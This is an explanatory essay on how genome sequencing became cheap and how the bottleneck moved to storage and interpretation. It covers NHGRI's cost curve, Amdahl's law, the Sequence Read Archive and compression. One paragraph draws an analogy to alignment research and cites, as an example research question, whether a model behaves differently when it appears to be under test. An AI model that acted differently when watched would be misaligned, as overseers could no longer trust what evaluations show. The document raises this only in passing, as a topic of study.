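# The fall in genome sequencing costs, the shift of the bottleneck to interpretation, and what it suggests for alignment research

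## The steps from a sample to a finding, and what makes one a bottleneck

Genome sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, of four kinds (A, C, G and T), and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. Genes that code for proteins make up a few percent of it. Some of the rest controls when those genes are active, and much of it has no known function. Doctors sequence patients to find the causes of inherited disease and to choose cancer treatments, and biologists sequence whole populations and species to study how genomes differ.

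For a long time, sequencing was the expensive step. At the large sequencing centres that the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) funds, the cost of reading a human genome fell 1,500-fold in under five years, from about $8.9 million in July 2007 to about $5,900 in April 2012. The figures come from a series reproduced in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026), both NHGRI staff.

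Knowledge of the genome did not grow 1,500-fold, though nobody has a good unit for measuring it. A crude gauge is the number of new publications with "whole genome sequencing" in the title or abstract, which Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put at 1,040 in 2005, 3,400 in 2010 and 25,400 in 2018. That is a 24-fold increase over thirteen years, and papers measure activity better than understanding. Cheaper sequencing did settle some questions. Researchers who sequenced large numbers of tumours found nearly three hundred genes whose mutations drive cancer. The same tools found many places in the genome associated with common diseases such as type 2 diabetes, but it proved much harder to tell which of them were responsible. Following one sample from the clinic to a result shows why cheaper sequencing helped so unevenly.

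### From a blood sample to a finding

Take a child with an unexplained disorder, whose doctor orders a whole-genome test.

**Collection and consent.** A nurse draws blood from the child, and often from the parents too, and the family signs a consent form. The scope of the consent matters because a genome can reveal a disease nobody asked about. *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2022) advises laboratories to state on the form whether they will look for such findings and what they will do with the parents' data. The laboratory also receives a description of the child's symptoms, usually as the doctor's clinic notes, and staff have to pick the relevant symptoms out of them.

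**Library preparation.** Technicians extract the DNA, break it into short fragments and attach known sequences to the ends so the machine can capture and copy each fragment. The resulting set of fragments is called a library.

**Sequencing.** The machine takes in the library and produces reads, which are short stretches of letters with a quality score for each letter. NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the notes to the institute's cost data, gives an average read length of 75 to 150 letters for the machines that took over in 2008. For these machines the institute assumes 30x coverage, meaning the machine reads each position thirty times on average. That works out to 90 billion letters per person, in 600 million to 1.2 billion reads.

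Sequencing machines read the genome repeatedly because they make mistakes. The accepted standard for a high-quality letter allows an error rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, a single pass over the genome would leave about 30 million errors, while two people differ at only about three million positions.

**Read mapping.** Sequencing doesn't record where in the genome each read came from, so software compares each read with the reference genome, a standard human sequence, and assigns it a position. Geneticists usually call this step alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment. Some stretches of the genome exist in several nearly identical copies, and a read from one of them may fit equally well in more than one place.

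**Variant calling.** Once the reads are in position, software uses the ones covering each point to infer whether the child differs from the reference there. If fifteen reads out of thirty show a G where the reference has an A, the child probably inherited a G from one parent. If only one read shows it, the machine probably made an error. The output is a list of millions of variants (places where a person's DNA differs from the reference).

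The calls are more reliable for some kinds of variant than for others. In *Best practices for the analytical validation of clinical whole-genome sequencing*, Marshall, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) consider the calls good for single-letter changes, but recommend that laboratories confirm more complex changes, such as rearranged segments, with a different technique before reporting them. Laboratories measure how often their software errs by running it on a truth set, a sample for which the correct calls are already known.

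**Annotation.** The laboratory then uses databases to label each variant with the gene it falls in, its predicted effect, how common it is in the population, and whether another laboratory has reported it in a patient. These labels determine which variants a person will look at, and they go out of date. ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their reported links to disease, offers new downloads every week. Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend that laboratories without continuous updating refresh their copy at least every quarter. A laboratory can therefore reanalyse an old genome and get a different answer without sequencing it again.

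**Interpretation.** Software filters the millions of variants down to a shortlist, and specialists judge whether any of them explains the disorder. A strict filter may remove the variant responsible, and a loose one leaves the specialists with too many candidates. They classify a variant as harmful, harmless, or of uncertain significance, which means the evidence is not enough to call it either way. Marshall and colleagues accept that software may do some of the classifying, but in their scheme a person must still make the final interpretation because it depends on the particular patient.

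**Validation.** Someone then has to test the judgement. The laboratory can check whether affected relatives carry the variant and healthy ones do not, and the doctor compares the result with the child's condition. In research, validation may mean putting the variant into cells or animals and observing what changes, which can take far longer than all the earlier steps combined.

The 1,500-fold fall applies to only part of this chain. NHGRI tracks what it calls production cost, which includes sample preparation, sequencing, initial data processing and depositing the data in a public database, but not read mapping or any later step.

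### Four things people call a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits how many finished results the chain produces. People also use the word for the step that costs the most, takes the longest, is short of qualified staff, or depends on an answer nobody has. These are often different steps, and they need different remedies.

Cost is the easiest property to distinguish from being a bottleneck. Sequencing can take most of a laboratory's budget while the machines are idle half the week. In that case, a cheaper machine would save money but produce no more diagnoses.

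Waiting time is a more misleading guide to the bottleneck, because a step can take a long time per item and still finish work at a high rate. Suppose a sequencing run takes ten days and carries 40 genomes, so the machine delivers an average of four genomes a day. A specialist who needs half a day for each genome finishes two a day. Each genome spends ten days in the machine and takes only half a day of the specialist's time, yet the specialist limits the laboratory's output, and her backlog grows by two genomes a day.

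That specialist is also an example of scarce staff, a shortage that a laboratory with money can ease, though slowly, since it has to find or train people. The size of a staff shortage is hard to judge from the outside. *The Medical Genome Initiative* (Marshall, Bick and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hospitals and research institutes in a North American consortium had sequenced more than 70,000 genomes to clinical standard and had fully interpreted and reported 5,000. The rest were not necessarily waiting for an expert, because most people sequenced by then had taken part in research projects, which may never need a clinical report on each participant. The two figures therefore don't show whether the shortage of interpreters was severe or mild.

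Hiring more people to do the same job does not supply missing knowledge. The vast majority of the sequence in a whole-genome test lies outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Some variants there cause disease, but Austin-Tse and colleagues describe the ability to interpret them as limited, apart from those that researchers have already characterised. To interpret a new one, specialists need other patients with the same variant, laboratory experiments on that stretch of DNA, or a better theory of what the stretch does.

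This shortage is partly why many projects read only the exome, the protein-coding regions and their immediate surroundings. Reading the exome cost between a third and a seventh as much as reading a whole genome. Researchers also expected the exome to contain the variants with very strong effects, which are the easiest to identify as the cause of a disease.

Still, cheaper sequencing can help supply the missing knowledge. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute sequencing's arrival in the clinic both to lower prices and to the accumulated results of earlier projects, which had linked variants to diseases in large numbers of people. Those projects needed cheap reads. So a fall in the price of one step can, after some years, ease a bottleneck at a later step, and it will help most where the missing knowledge is the kind that more genomes provide.

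### What a cheaper step does to the total

Cost and output follow different rules. The cost of a result is the sum of the costs of the steps. The output of the chain is the smallest of the steps' capacities:

total cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

output = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

where cᵢ is what step i costs per genome and rᵢ is the number of genomes it can finish per day.

In an invented example, sequencing a genome costs 90 and analysing it, which covers every step after sequencing, costs 10. Then sequencing becomes 100 times cheaper and nothing else changes.

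| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 90 | 0.9 |
| Analysis | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9 |
| Analysis as a share of the total | 10% | 92% |

The hundredfold improvement makes the finished result about nine times cheaper. Analysis grows from a small share of the total cost to nearly all of it, but its own cost doesn't change, so a rising share is not evidence that analysis has become harder or slower. The table also doesn't show output. If the laboratory from the earlier example raises its sequencing capacity from four genomes a day to 400, its specialist still finishes two a day. Each genome costs about a ninth as much, but the number of diagnoses stays the same and the backlog grows by 398 genomes a day.

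The cost calculation is a form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with time rather than cost. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that connecting many processors could make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs managed data, and this work appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a specialised machine might halve this work but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Computers could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast as before, however fast the rest of the work became.

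His paper contains no equations. The formula usually given appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. Let s be the fraction of the work that does not speed up and p = 1 − s the fraction that does, and let N be the factor by which it speeds up. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

and as N grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/s. In the invented example s is 0.1 and N is 100, which gives 9.2, and even free sequencing could not get beyond 10.

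Gustafson quoted the formula in order to dispute its use. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential part of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which the formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group measured more than 1,000. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes a fixed amount of work, while users with a bigger machine run a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps. In his programs the sequential parts, such as loading the program, stayed about the same size while the parallel part grew, so the sequential share shrank towards zero.

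Geneticists likewise used their savings to sequence more people. Whether Gustafson's escape works for them depends on whether the slow step grows with the job. In the invented example, a laboratory that keeps its budget of 100 after the price fall, and has to analyse each genome separately, gets about nine genomes instead of one. If a single analysis costing 10 could serve the whole batch, the remaining 90 would buy a hundred. Diagnosing individual patients is close to the first situation, since every patient has a new list of variants and a new set of symptoms. Comparing thousands of genomes to estimate how common each variant is comes closer to the second.

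Speeding up the slow step itself also raises the ceiling. Amdahl thought it hard to foresee how engineers would get past any particular bottleneck, but observed that they had got past the earlier ones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes a related argument about what he calls weak links in the economy as a whole. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, partly because a person still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. On his account, the large gains from AI will come only when machines can do the vast majority of such tasks.

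### The comparison with alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it is experimental. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, then builds the test, runs the model through it many times, collects the transcripts (the full record of what the model wrote and did), scores them, and decides whether the scores support the claim. Research agents, AI systems that plan, run and write up experiments with little human help, can now do many of the middle steps cheaply, much as the new machines made DNA sequencing cheap after 2008. If judging what a result means stays slow, the arithmetic of the 90 and the 10 should apply, and laboratories could end up with far more experiments than findings. But unlike a sequencing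 machine, which only produces reads, a research agent also writes the interpretation, and someone then has to work out how far to trust it.

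## How sequencing became cheap, and what the cost curve leaves out

The fall in NHGRI's production cost began with a change in how machines read DNA. Until late 2007, the centres in the institute's record used capillary sequencing, a refined form of a method that the biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. It handles each DNA fragment separately. In January 2008, the centres in the record switched to machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once.

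### Sanger sequencing

Sanger's method reads a fragment by making copies of it that stop at every possible length. Technicians first put the fragment into bacteria, which multiply and produce enough identical copies. They mix these copies with an enzyme that builds a matching strand letter by letter, a supply of the four letters, and a small amount of altered letters. Copying stops when the enzyme adds an altered letter, and each of the four kinds carries a different-coloured dye. Because altered letters are rare in the mix, some strands stop after ten letters, others after eleven, and others at lengths up to several hundred. The colour at the end of each strand shows which letter is at that position.

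The machine then sorts the strands by length. An electric field pulls them through a hair-thin glass tube, the capillary, which contains a gel that slows long strands more than short ones. A laser near the far end makes the dyes glow, and a detector records the colours in the order they arrive, which gives the sequence. Longer strands are harder to sort, since a strand of 900 letters moves almost as fast as one of 901. The method could reach nearly 1,000 letters per read, but NHGRI's centres settled on about 500 as the best compromise between cost and usefulness, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026), a history of the record that Wetterstrand herself compiles.

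A standard sequencing machine of the period had 96 capillaries, each of which read one fragment at a time. At 550 letters per read, one run produced about 53,000 letters. NHGRI assumed 6x coverage for a human genome in those years, which is 18 billion letters, or about 340,000 runs. Each read also needed its own bacterial colony and reaction, so sequencing twice as many letters took nearly twice as much work and material.

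### Sequencing by synthesis

The British firm Solexa, which the American company Illumina bought in 2007, developed sequencing by synthesis, the method behind most of the later fall in cost. Technicians wash the library of DNA fragments over a glass slide covered with short DNA strands. These strands catch the known sequences at the fragments' ends, so that single fragments stick at different spots. An enzyme then copies each fragment where it sits until the spot holds a cluster of about a thousand identical strands, which together can give off enough light to detect.

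The machine reads all the clusters together, one letter per cycle:

1. It floods the slide with the four letters. Each carries a coloured dye and a chemical cap that stops any further letter from joining.
2. An enzyme adds one letter to every growing strand, and the cap prevents a second.
3. The machine washes away the spare letters and photographs the slide. The colour of each cluster shows which letter its strands have just gained.
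4. Another chemical removes the dye and the cap, and the next cycle starts.

After 150 cycles, the colours at one spot give a read of 150 letters.

The price per letter fell because all the clusters on a slide share the same chemicals and the same round of photographs. If engineers pack twice as many clusters onto the slide, they get twice as many letters for nearly the same chemicals, machine time and labour. A slide with a billion clusters yields a billion letters per cycle, compared with 53,000 from a complete Sanger run.

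The method's drawback is that its reads are short. In every cycle a few strands in each cluster miss their letter or run one ahead, and after enough cycles the colours become hard to tell apart. NHGRI's progress reports list runs of 35 to 100 cycles, so the earliest machines gave reads less than a tenth as long as Sanger's. A 35-letter read can match many places in a genome, and the method is cheap for human DNA largely because there is a reference genome to place the reads on.

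### A dearer machine and a cheaper sample

Sharing also moves the cost from the sample to the machine. If a laboratory spreads the price of a machine over three years, as NHGRI does, then

cost per genome = machine price / (3 × genomes per year) + chemicals per genome

In February Ultima Genomics (2026), a Californian manufacturer, priced its largest sequencer at $1.25 million and gave its capacity as more than 60,000 human genomes a year at 30x coverage. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced new chemicals that, it claims, bring a genome down to $60. Taking both figures at face value and treating the $60 as the chemicals alone:

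| Genomes per year | Machine, per genome | Chemicals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $7 | $60 | $67 |
| 10,000 | $42 | $60 | $102 |
| 1,000 | $417 | $60 | $477 |
| 100 | $4,167 | $60 | $4,227 |

Staff, sample preparation and electricity would cost extra. A hospital that tests 1,000 patients a year would probably do better to send its samples to a large centre. Only an owner who keeps the machine full gets the $60 price, so it makes sense for the owner to keep it full even when the specialists who handle the results already have a backlog.

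### The record from 2001 to 2022

NHGRI began collecting costs from its centres in October 2001 to help manage its grants. Its graph compares these costs with a version of Moore's law in which computing power doubles every two years. The table below splits the record where the pace changed. The last column shows how far the cost would have fallen at the pace of Moore's law.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | At end | Fall | Fall under Moore's law |
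|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95,263,072 | $8,927,342 | 10.7 times | 7.6 times |
| July 2007 to January 2012 | $8,927,342 | $7,666 | 1,165 times | 4.8 times |
| January 2012 to April 2015 | $7,666 | $4,211 | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | 3.1 times | 1.1 times |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | about $525 | 2.6 times | 10.7 times |

The cost of Sanger sequencing was already falling slightly faster than Moore's law. Sequencing costs then fell more than a thousandfold in four and a half years, which is why lecturers still show the graph. Since January 2012, they have fallen more slowly than Moore's law, dropping 15-fold in a little over ten years, compared with 36-fold for computing, so people who cite sequencing as improving faster than computing are describing a period that ended more than a decade ago.

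The switch to new machines cut the cost of sequencing by a smaller factor than later improvements to those machines did. The cost per genome fell about fivefold between October 2007, the last Sanger entry, and April 2008, the first entry for Illumina and a similar rival called SOLiD. Over the next 45 months it fell another 176-fold, as engineers improved machines that the centres already used in production. The start of the drop also partly reflects how NHGRI compiled the curve. The centres were reporting on their new machines before 2008, but NHGRI left these out of the curve until then, so any earlier improvement in them appears as part of one sudden step.

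Economists describe this kind of progress with an S-curve. A method improves slowly while people learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some physical limit. For Sanger sequencing the limit was one fragment per capillary. For sequencing by synthesis, one limit is how closely clusters can sit before the camera can no longer separate them. A long fall in cost is usually several S-curves end to end, each from a different method or machine design. The joins are easy to miss on a twenty-year graph, but forecasts that ignore them can be far off. Projecting the pace of 2007 to 2012 forward from January 2012 would have given a cost of about $47 per genome in April 2015, when NHGRI recorded $4,211.

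The cost per genome also rose at times, from $5,901 in April 2012 to $6,618 that October, and from $4,008 in January 2014 to $5,731 that October. Lower output could explain the 2014 rise. The centres produced 184 trillion letters in the quarter to January 2014 but only 56 trillion in the quarter to October, so the cost of the machines was spread over fewer genomes. This doesn't explain the 2012 rise, because output increased in the quarter when the cost peaked. NHGRI was then funding three centres that ran several kinds of machine on many projects, and a change in that mix could have raised the average by 12%.

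In January 2014 Illumina launched the HiSeq X Ten, the machine that ended the plateau, and claimed the first $1,000 genome at 30x coverage. *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome*, a history of sequencing prices, records that buyers had to purchase a $10 million system and that the claimed price left out overheads such as electricity. The machine's effect appeared in NHGRI's figures about eighteen months later. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that the chemistry had hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. By that account the X Ten was a late improvement to an old method, which may be why the figures flattened again so soon.

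### How NHGRI arrives at a cost per genome

The centres reported what they spent and how many letters they produced. From these, NHGRI worked out the cost of a megabase, which is a million letters, and multiplied:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the length of the human genome in megabases. NHGRI assumed a level of coverage based on read length, because shorter reads have to overlap more often before software can assemble a genome, and it changed that assumption twice in six months.

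| | October 2007 | January 2008 | April 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Sanger | 454 | Illumina and SOLiD |
| Read length (letters) | 500–600 | 300–400 | 75–150 |
| Cost per megabase | $397.09 | $102.13 | $15.03 |
| Assumed coverage | 6x | 10x | 30x |
| Cost per genome | $7,147,571 | $3,063,820 | $1,352,982 |

The 454, an early parallel machine sold by Roche, appears in the curve for a single quarter.

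Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a DNA base fell 26-fold, but the cost of sequencing a genome fell only fivefold because each genome now required five times as many sequenced bases. From July 2007 to January 2012, bases became about 5,800 times cheaper to sequence and genomes 1,165 times cheaper. The cost per genome matters to a geneticist spending a grant, but the people who run the computers are more affected by the fivefold increase in data to store and map for each genome.

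For most of the period, the curve shows estimated costs for genomes that nobody sequenced. The centres were sequencing other species, the protein-coding parts of human genes, and human samples at low coverage, and NHGRI calculated the cost of a human genome from the average cost per letter of DNA across this work. Human DNA did not make up most of the centres' output until 2009. From the start of the record to October 2007, they produced enough sequence to cover about 31 human genomes at 6x.

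The dog genome, which is about the same size as the human one, offers a rough check on the curve. It was published in 2005 and cost about $30 million, while the curve put a human-sized genome at $13.8 million that October. The gap doesn't mean NHGRI's arithmetic was wrong, because the dog project ran for a long time and paid the higher prices of earlier quarters, while the curve prices a genome as if a centre could finish it within three months at that quarter's rate. When costs are falling quickly, any real project will cost more than the curve shows.

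After 2015 the centres did sequence whole human genomes in large numbers, so the figure came closer to the cost of a real product. But the published table is unreliable for those years. In Wetterstrand and LoTempio's version, the cost per genome for May 2016 is $4,046, although the cost per megabase beside it implies about $1,170. The entries for August and November 2016 repeat those for July and October 2015 to the dollar, which looks like a copying error. The final entry, for May 2022, is $562. HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2010-2022 (Thousands USD)* (2023), which draws on the same NHGRI data, ends at $525. The last cost per megabase, $0.006, implies roughly $540 per genome. Given rounding, that fits either number, so it is safe to say the record ends between $500 and $600.

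### What the figure includes

NHGRI drew up its list of costs together with staff from the sequencing centres. Anything outside routine production stays out.

| Part of the work | In the cost curve? |
|---|---|
| Staff, management, utilities, chemicals and supplies | Yes |
| Sequencing machines and other large equipment | Yes, spread over three years |
| Software that runs the production line, and first processing of the data | Yes |
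| Depositing the data in a public database | Yes |
| Overheads on all of the above | Yes |
| Quality control for sequencing projects | No |
| Developing better sequencing technology | No |
| Developing software for production or analysis | No |
| Managing individual projects | No |
| Computing equipment | No |
| Genome assembly, read mapping, variant calling and interpretation | No |

These exclusions made sense because NHGRI collected the figures to track how efficiently its centres produced sequence, and the cost of interpreting a tumour genome would have been of little use for that. Readers go wrong when they take the curve as the cost of learning something from a genome. Even for the price of the reads alone, NHGRI's own accounts differ slightly. Its primer on sequencing costs lists project management and some computer equipment among the items that centres report, but the notes to the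 curve exclude both.

The curve's largest omission is an earlier expense, the reference genome that the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. Every cheap human genome since 2008 depends on that reference. The NHGRI primer estimates that producing it cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Laboratories now use it for free, while a species without a reference needs higher coverage and more analysis. So the $1,000 genome was the price of enough short reads to compare one more person with a sequence that taxpayers had already paid for.

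The curve also leaves out development costs. While the large centres were cutting their production costs, NHGRI ran a separate programme to fund new sequencing technology, with the $1,000 genome as its goal. The curve reflects the resulting price falls but excludes what the programme spent. The early figures have a smaller problem, because they do include some development costs. During the Human Genome Project the centres reported "fully loaded" costs, which covered some technology and software development, and NHGRI narrowed the definition afterwards. Some of the decline before 2008 may therefore come from the change in accounting, although the later categories stayed stable through the years of the steepest fall. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that NHGRI does not adjust for inflation either, but inflation over two decades is tiny compared with a roughly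 180,000-fold fall in cost.

The curve also assumes lower coverage than some buyers need. Cancer specialists compare a tumour with the patient's healthy tissue and may read them at more than 90x, which at least triples the number of letters to read. Clinical laboratories have to meet higher standards than the research centres in NHGRI's record.

The curve does show that the cost of producing sequence collapsed, and no plausible correction to the accounts would change that. The centres' sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, and by 2022 their total output would have been enough to cover about 220,000 human genomes at 30x.

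### Prices in 2026

NHGRI's record stops in May 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace it. Research funding now goes to many more groups, and the machines on sale produce different kinds of data. Some give very long reads, which cost more but let researchers assemble a genome without relying on a reference genome. Most of the available figures for later years are prices that sellers ask or advertise.

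These differ from a measured cost. NHGRI added up what its centres had already spent, including salaries and overheads. A list price is what a supplier asks before any discount, and it may be above or below what the product costs to make. An advertised "$100 genome" usually covers only the chemicals for one sample on a machine running at full capacity. The X Ten's advertised cost can be compared with a later measurement. Illumina claimed $1,000, and NHGRI's centres recorded $1,363 and then $1,245 in the second half of 2015. A gap of a quarter to a third is modest, but these centres were among the largest and most experienced users in the world.

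Illumina, which had about 80% of the market in 2022, claims a cost of about $200 per genome on its NovaSeq X machines. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, a review of sequencing costs, says this requires the machine to be fully used, and puts the cost in many research settings at about $600. Ultima announced a $100 genome in May 2022, according to Upworthy Science's *What will the $100 genome mean?*. It claimed $60 this October. Complete Genomics describes a "sub-$100 genome" in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024). All three companies were describing their own products.

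List prices are higher. In February, Illumina (2026) priced TruPath at $395 per genome, including all consumables and software analysis at 30x or more. TruPath adds information about which reads lay near each other on the original DNA, which helps with regions where short reads are hard to place. *Sequencing Costs*, a guide for people who train machine-learning models on biological data, assumed $3 per billion letters in August 2025 and described this as achievable on most of the newest sequencers. At that rate, a genome at 30x costs $270, plus library preparation. NHGRI's last entry, $6 per billion letters, was twice as high but included labour and overheads, so the comparison overstates the fall since 2022.

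Headline prices usually exclude sample preparation, data storage and interpretation. According to the same review of sequencing costs, a complete clinical test costs about $3,400, so cutting the cost of the sequencing step from $200 to $60 would reduce the total by about 4%.

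## Storing and moving the data

Geneticists expected disk space to run short first, because hard disks were improving more slowly than sequencing machines. For decades, engineers had roughly doubled the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk every year. If disk space became cheaper at the same rate, a dollar bought about 23 times as much of it in January 2012 as in July 2007, but about 5,800 times as much sequence. A laboratory that kept all its data and spent the same amount on sequencing throughout would have needed a disk budget about 250 times larger by January 2012.

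Grant's *The DNA Data Problem* quotes David Haussler, who directed a research centre at the University of California, Santa Cruz, as saying, "Data handling is now the bottleneck." Haussler added that a genome cost more to analyse than to sequence. "Data handling" covers both storage and analysis, so the quotation doesn't show how much of the problem was disk space.

### The size of one genome

Software writes a new file at each stage after sequencing. For a human genome at about 30x in 2011, the sizes were roughly these:

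| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Letters, with a quality score for each | 250 gigabytes |
| Mapped reads | The same, with each read's position on the reference genome | 300 gigabytes |
| Variants | Differences from the reference | Under 1 gigabyte |

The first file is large because it uses one character for each DNA letter and another for that letter's quality score. At 30x coverage, these characters take up 180 gigabytes, not counting the names of the reads. The list of variants is about 1,700 times smaller than the mapped reads. Its three million single-letter differences take up about 170 megabytes, and all the other variants take up less than 10 megabytes.

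Moving 300 gigabytes over a connection of 10 megabytes a second takes about 8.5 hours. That is tolerable for one patient, since the sequencing took eleven or twelve days, but it is too slow for a large centre. Lockwood, in *The $1000 Genome*, estimated that a HiSeq X Ten running at capacity would produce 340 genomes a week, or 30 to 50 terabytes of compressed reads. Sending one week's output over the same connection would take five to eight weeks.

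Lockwood's prices suggest that disks were affordable for anyone who could buy the machine. At $300 per terabyte, disks for a year's reads would have cost $470,000 to $780,000, while the chemicals for those genomes cost about $14 million. Laboratories also needed space for temporary files. In a project that Lockwood worked on, 438 genomes needed 330 terabytes at the peak, of which 230 held temporary files created by the software. A laboratory can delete these files and reuse the space, but an archive that promises to keep everything has to pay to store the data from all earlier years as well as the current one.

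### The Sequence Read Archive

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) created the Sequence Read Archive (SRA) in 2007 to hold reads from the new machines. It shares data with partner archives at the European Bioinformatics Institute and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ). Researchers deposit the reads behind most published studies in one of the three, so others can check the results or reuse the data.

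In February 2011 NCBI announced that it would close the SRA because of budget constraints. Under the schedule in NLM's notice, *NCBI To Discontinue Sequence Read Archive and Peptidome* (2011), the archive would stop accepting some types of data within weeks and all submissions within a year. NCBI's managers also thought the archive had a limited life, because few biologists would need the reads once software had turned them into variants or gene measurements. Most existing users were specialists in large genome projects or new methods. Some users also complained, chiefly that depositors described their samples so poorly that the right data was hard to find.

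Storage was a minor part of the cost of running a database like the SRA, so cheaper disks alone would not have saved it. Most of the money went to the staff who processed submissions, maintained the system and wrote software. The archive survived because NIH funded it, at first with an interim commitment until 1 October 2011, according to an NCBI notice quoted in *Sequence/short read archive (SRA) back from the dead* (2011). NCBI later announced that it would continue to run the SRA as NIH's primary archive for this kind of data.

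By 2016 the SRA held almost four petabases (a petabase is a million billion letters). About half was open to anyone, and the rest was restricted, mostly to protect the people it came from. NIH's *Council of Councils Working Group on Sequence Read Archive Data Report* (2020) put the archive at 13.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in NCBI's standard format, plus 23 petabytes of researchers' original files. BioData Catalyst's *Release Note* (March 2026) announced access to more than 30 petabytes of SRA data through its research platform.

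The number of letters stored has grown more, but its growth is slowing. The European archive, which mirrors the American one, held 108 petabases in January 2025, of which 67 were public. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* gives that total and a doubling time of about 45 months.

Storage can still run out. DDBJ (2026) reported that it lacked the capacity to copy all the public SRA files, so it began copying only some of them in October 2023 and stopped entirely in March 2025. It had resumed by February 2026. Researchers could still download the missing files from the American and European archives.

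### Sequencing again instead of storing

If reading DNA gets cheaper faster than storing it, a laboratory may save money by deleting the reads, keeping the DNA in a freezer and sequencing it again when someone needs the data. DNA also doesn't go out of date as file formats do. The comparison is

cost of keeping = s × T

cost of sequencing again = n × C

where s is the yearly storage cost, T the number of years, n the number of times that someone will need the reads again, and C the cost of sequencing.

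NIH's working group gave an average cloud cost of $150,000 a month for a copy of about 10 petabytes, or $15 per terabyte a month. At that rate, storing a 300-gigabyte file would cost $54 a year, or $540 over ten years. NHGRI's last recorded cost of producing a genome was between $500 and $600. On these figures, deleting the reads and resequencing on request would save money if researchers asked for them less than once a decade on average. Compressing the file to a third of its size would cut the ten-year storage cost to $180, which would strengthen the case for keeping it.

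Bacteria suit this approach well because their genomes are small and a laboratory can grow more of them. It fails when the sample is irreplaceable. A surgeon removes a tumour once, and an ancient bone may yield only enough DNA for one attempt. *Biological data sciences in genome research* (2015) proposes deciding what to keep by the "preciousness" of the sample, archiving everything for a rare cancer but only processed results for samples that are easy to obtain.

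The argument is also weak for a shared archive, since the person who wants the reads usually doesn't have the DNA. NIH's working group found that users had requested 99% of the SRA records in its analysis at least once over three years. That overstates how many records researchers needed, since some run software over every new submission, but it still gives little support to the idea that old reads mostly go unused.

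### Making the files smaller

Reference-based compression works because people's genomes are so similar. Once software has mapped a read to the reference, it can store the read's position and any letters that differ, instead of the whole read. Positions take little space if the reads are sorted by position, because the file can record the short distance from the previous read. At 30x coverage with reads of 100 letters, a new read starts about every three positions. Reads that match nowhere on the reference need more space, because the software has to store them in full or first piece them together into longer sequences.

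The European Bioinformatics Institute developed this approach into a format called CRAM. Early results in 2011 suggested it could make files 10 to 30 times smaller. By 2016, the usual figure for CRAM files that kept all the information was about 30% smaller than BAM, the standard format for mapped reads.

Quality scores probably explain most of the difference. A letter has four possible values and takes two bits. A quality score has between 63 and 94 possible values, which can take six bits or more, and the reference genome doesn't help predict it. NIH's working group found that quality scores made up 60% to 70% of the bytes in the SRA's standard format. If compression reduced everything else to nothing without changing the scores, the file would shrink by only 30% to 40%. BAM files differ somewhat from the SRA's format, so the match with CRAM's 30% is approximate. But a file can't become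 ten times smaller unless the software discards or simplifies most of the scores, so the early figures make sense only for that kind of compression.

Simplifying the scores means rounding them. A quality score Q expresses the estimated probability p that a letter is wrong:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(p)

A quality score of 30 means a one in 1,000 chance of error, and a score of 20 means one in 100. Software can sort the scores into, for example, eight groups, so that each takes three bits instead of six. NCBI's SRA Lite format goes much further and marks each whole read only as "pass" or "reject". According to NCBI's *SRA Data Formats*, every letter in a read then gets the same score, 30 for a pass or 3 for a reject. For a read of 150 letters, one mark replaces up to 900 bits of quality data.

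Losing individual quality scores mainly hurts people who look for variants. If one read in thirty shows an unusual letter, its quality score helps software decide whether the machine made a mistake, but in SRA Lite a doubtful letter has the same score as the good ones around it. Searching for a virus or measuring gene activity depends much less on individual scores. In 2020 NIH's working group thought that removing the scores from the standard files would be too extreme, and it recommended keeping versions with and without them. NCBI then began to distribute SRA Lite more widely and planned to hold only that version on its own servers from about spring 2023, with full scores still available in the cloud (NCBI, 2022).

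Keeping only the variants saves far more space, but better software can't then improve the result. Researchers in the 1000 Genomes Project, an early survey of human variation, mapped and analysed their reads again many times as methods improved, which they could not have done from a list of variants. For experiments that only measure how active each gene is, a summary loses less, and software can produce it while the sequencing machine is still running.

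Compression also gives a one-time saving, while the archives keep growing. *The European Bioinformatics Institute in 2017* reports that CRAM had slowed the growth in volume, but that the volume was still doubling around every twelve months. At that rate, making every file three times smaller offsets about 19 months of growth. At the 45-month doubling time of 2025, it offsets almost six years.

### Moving the analysis to the data

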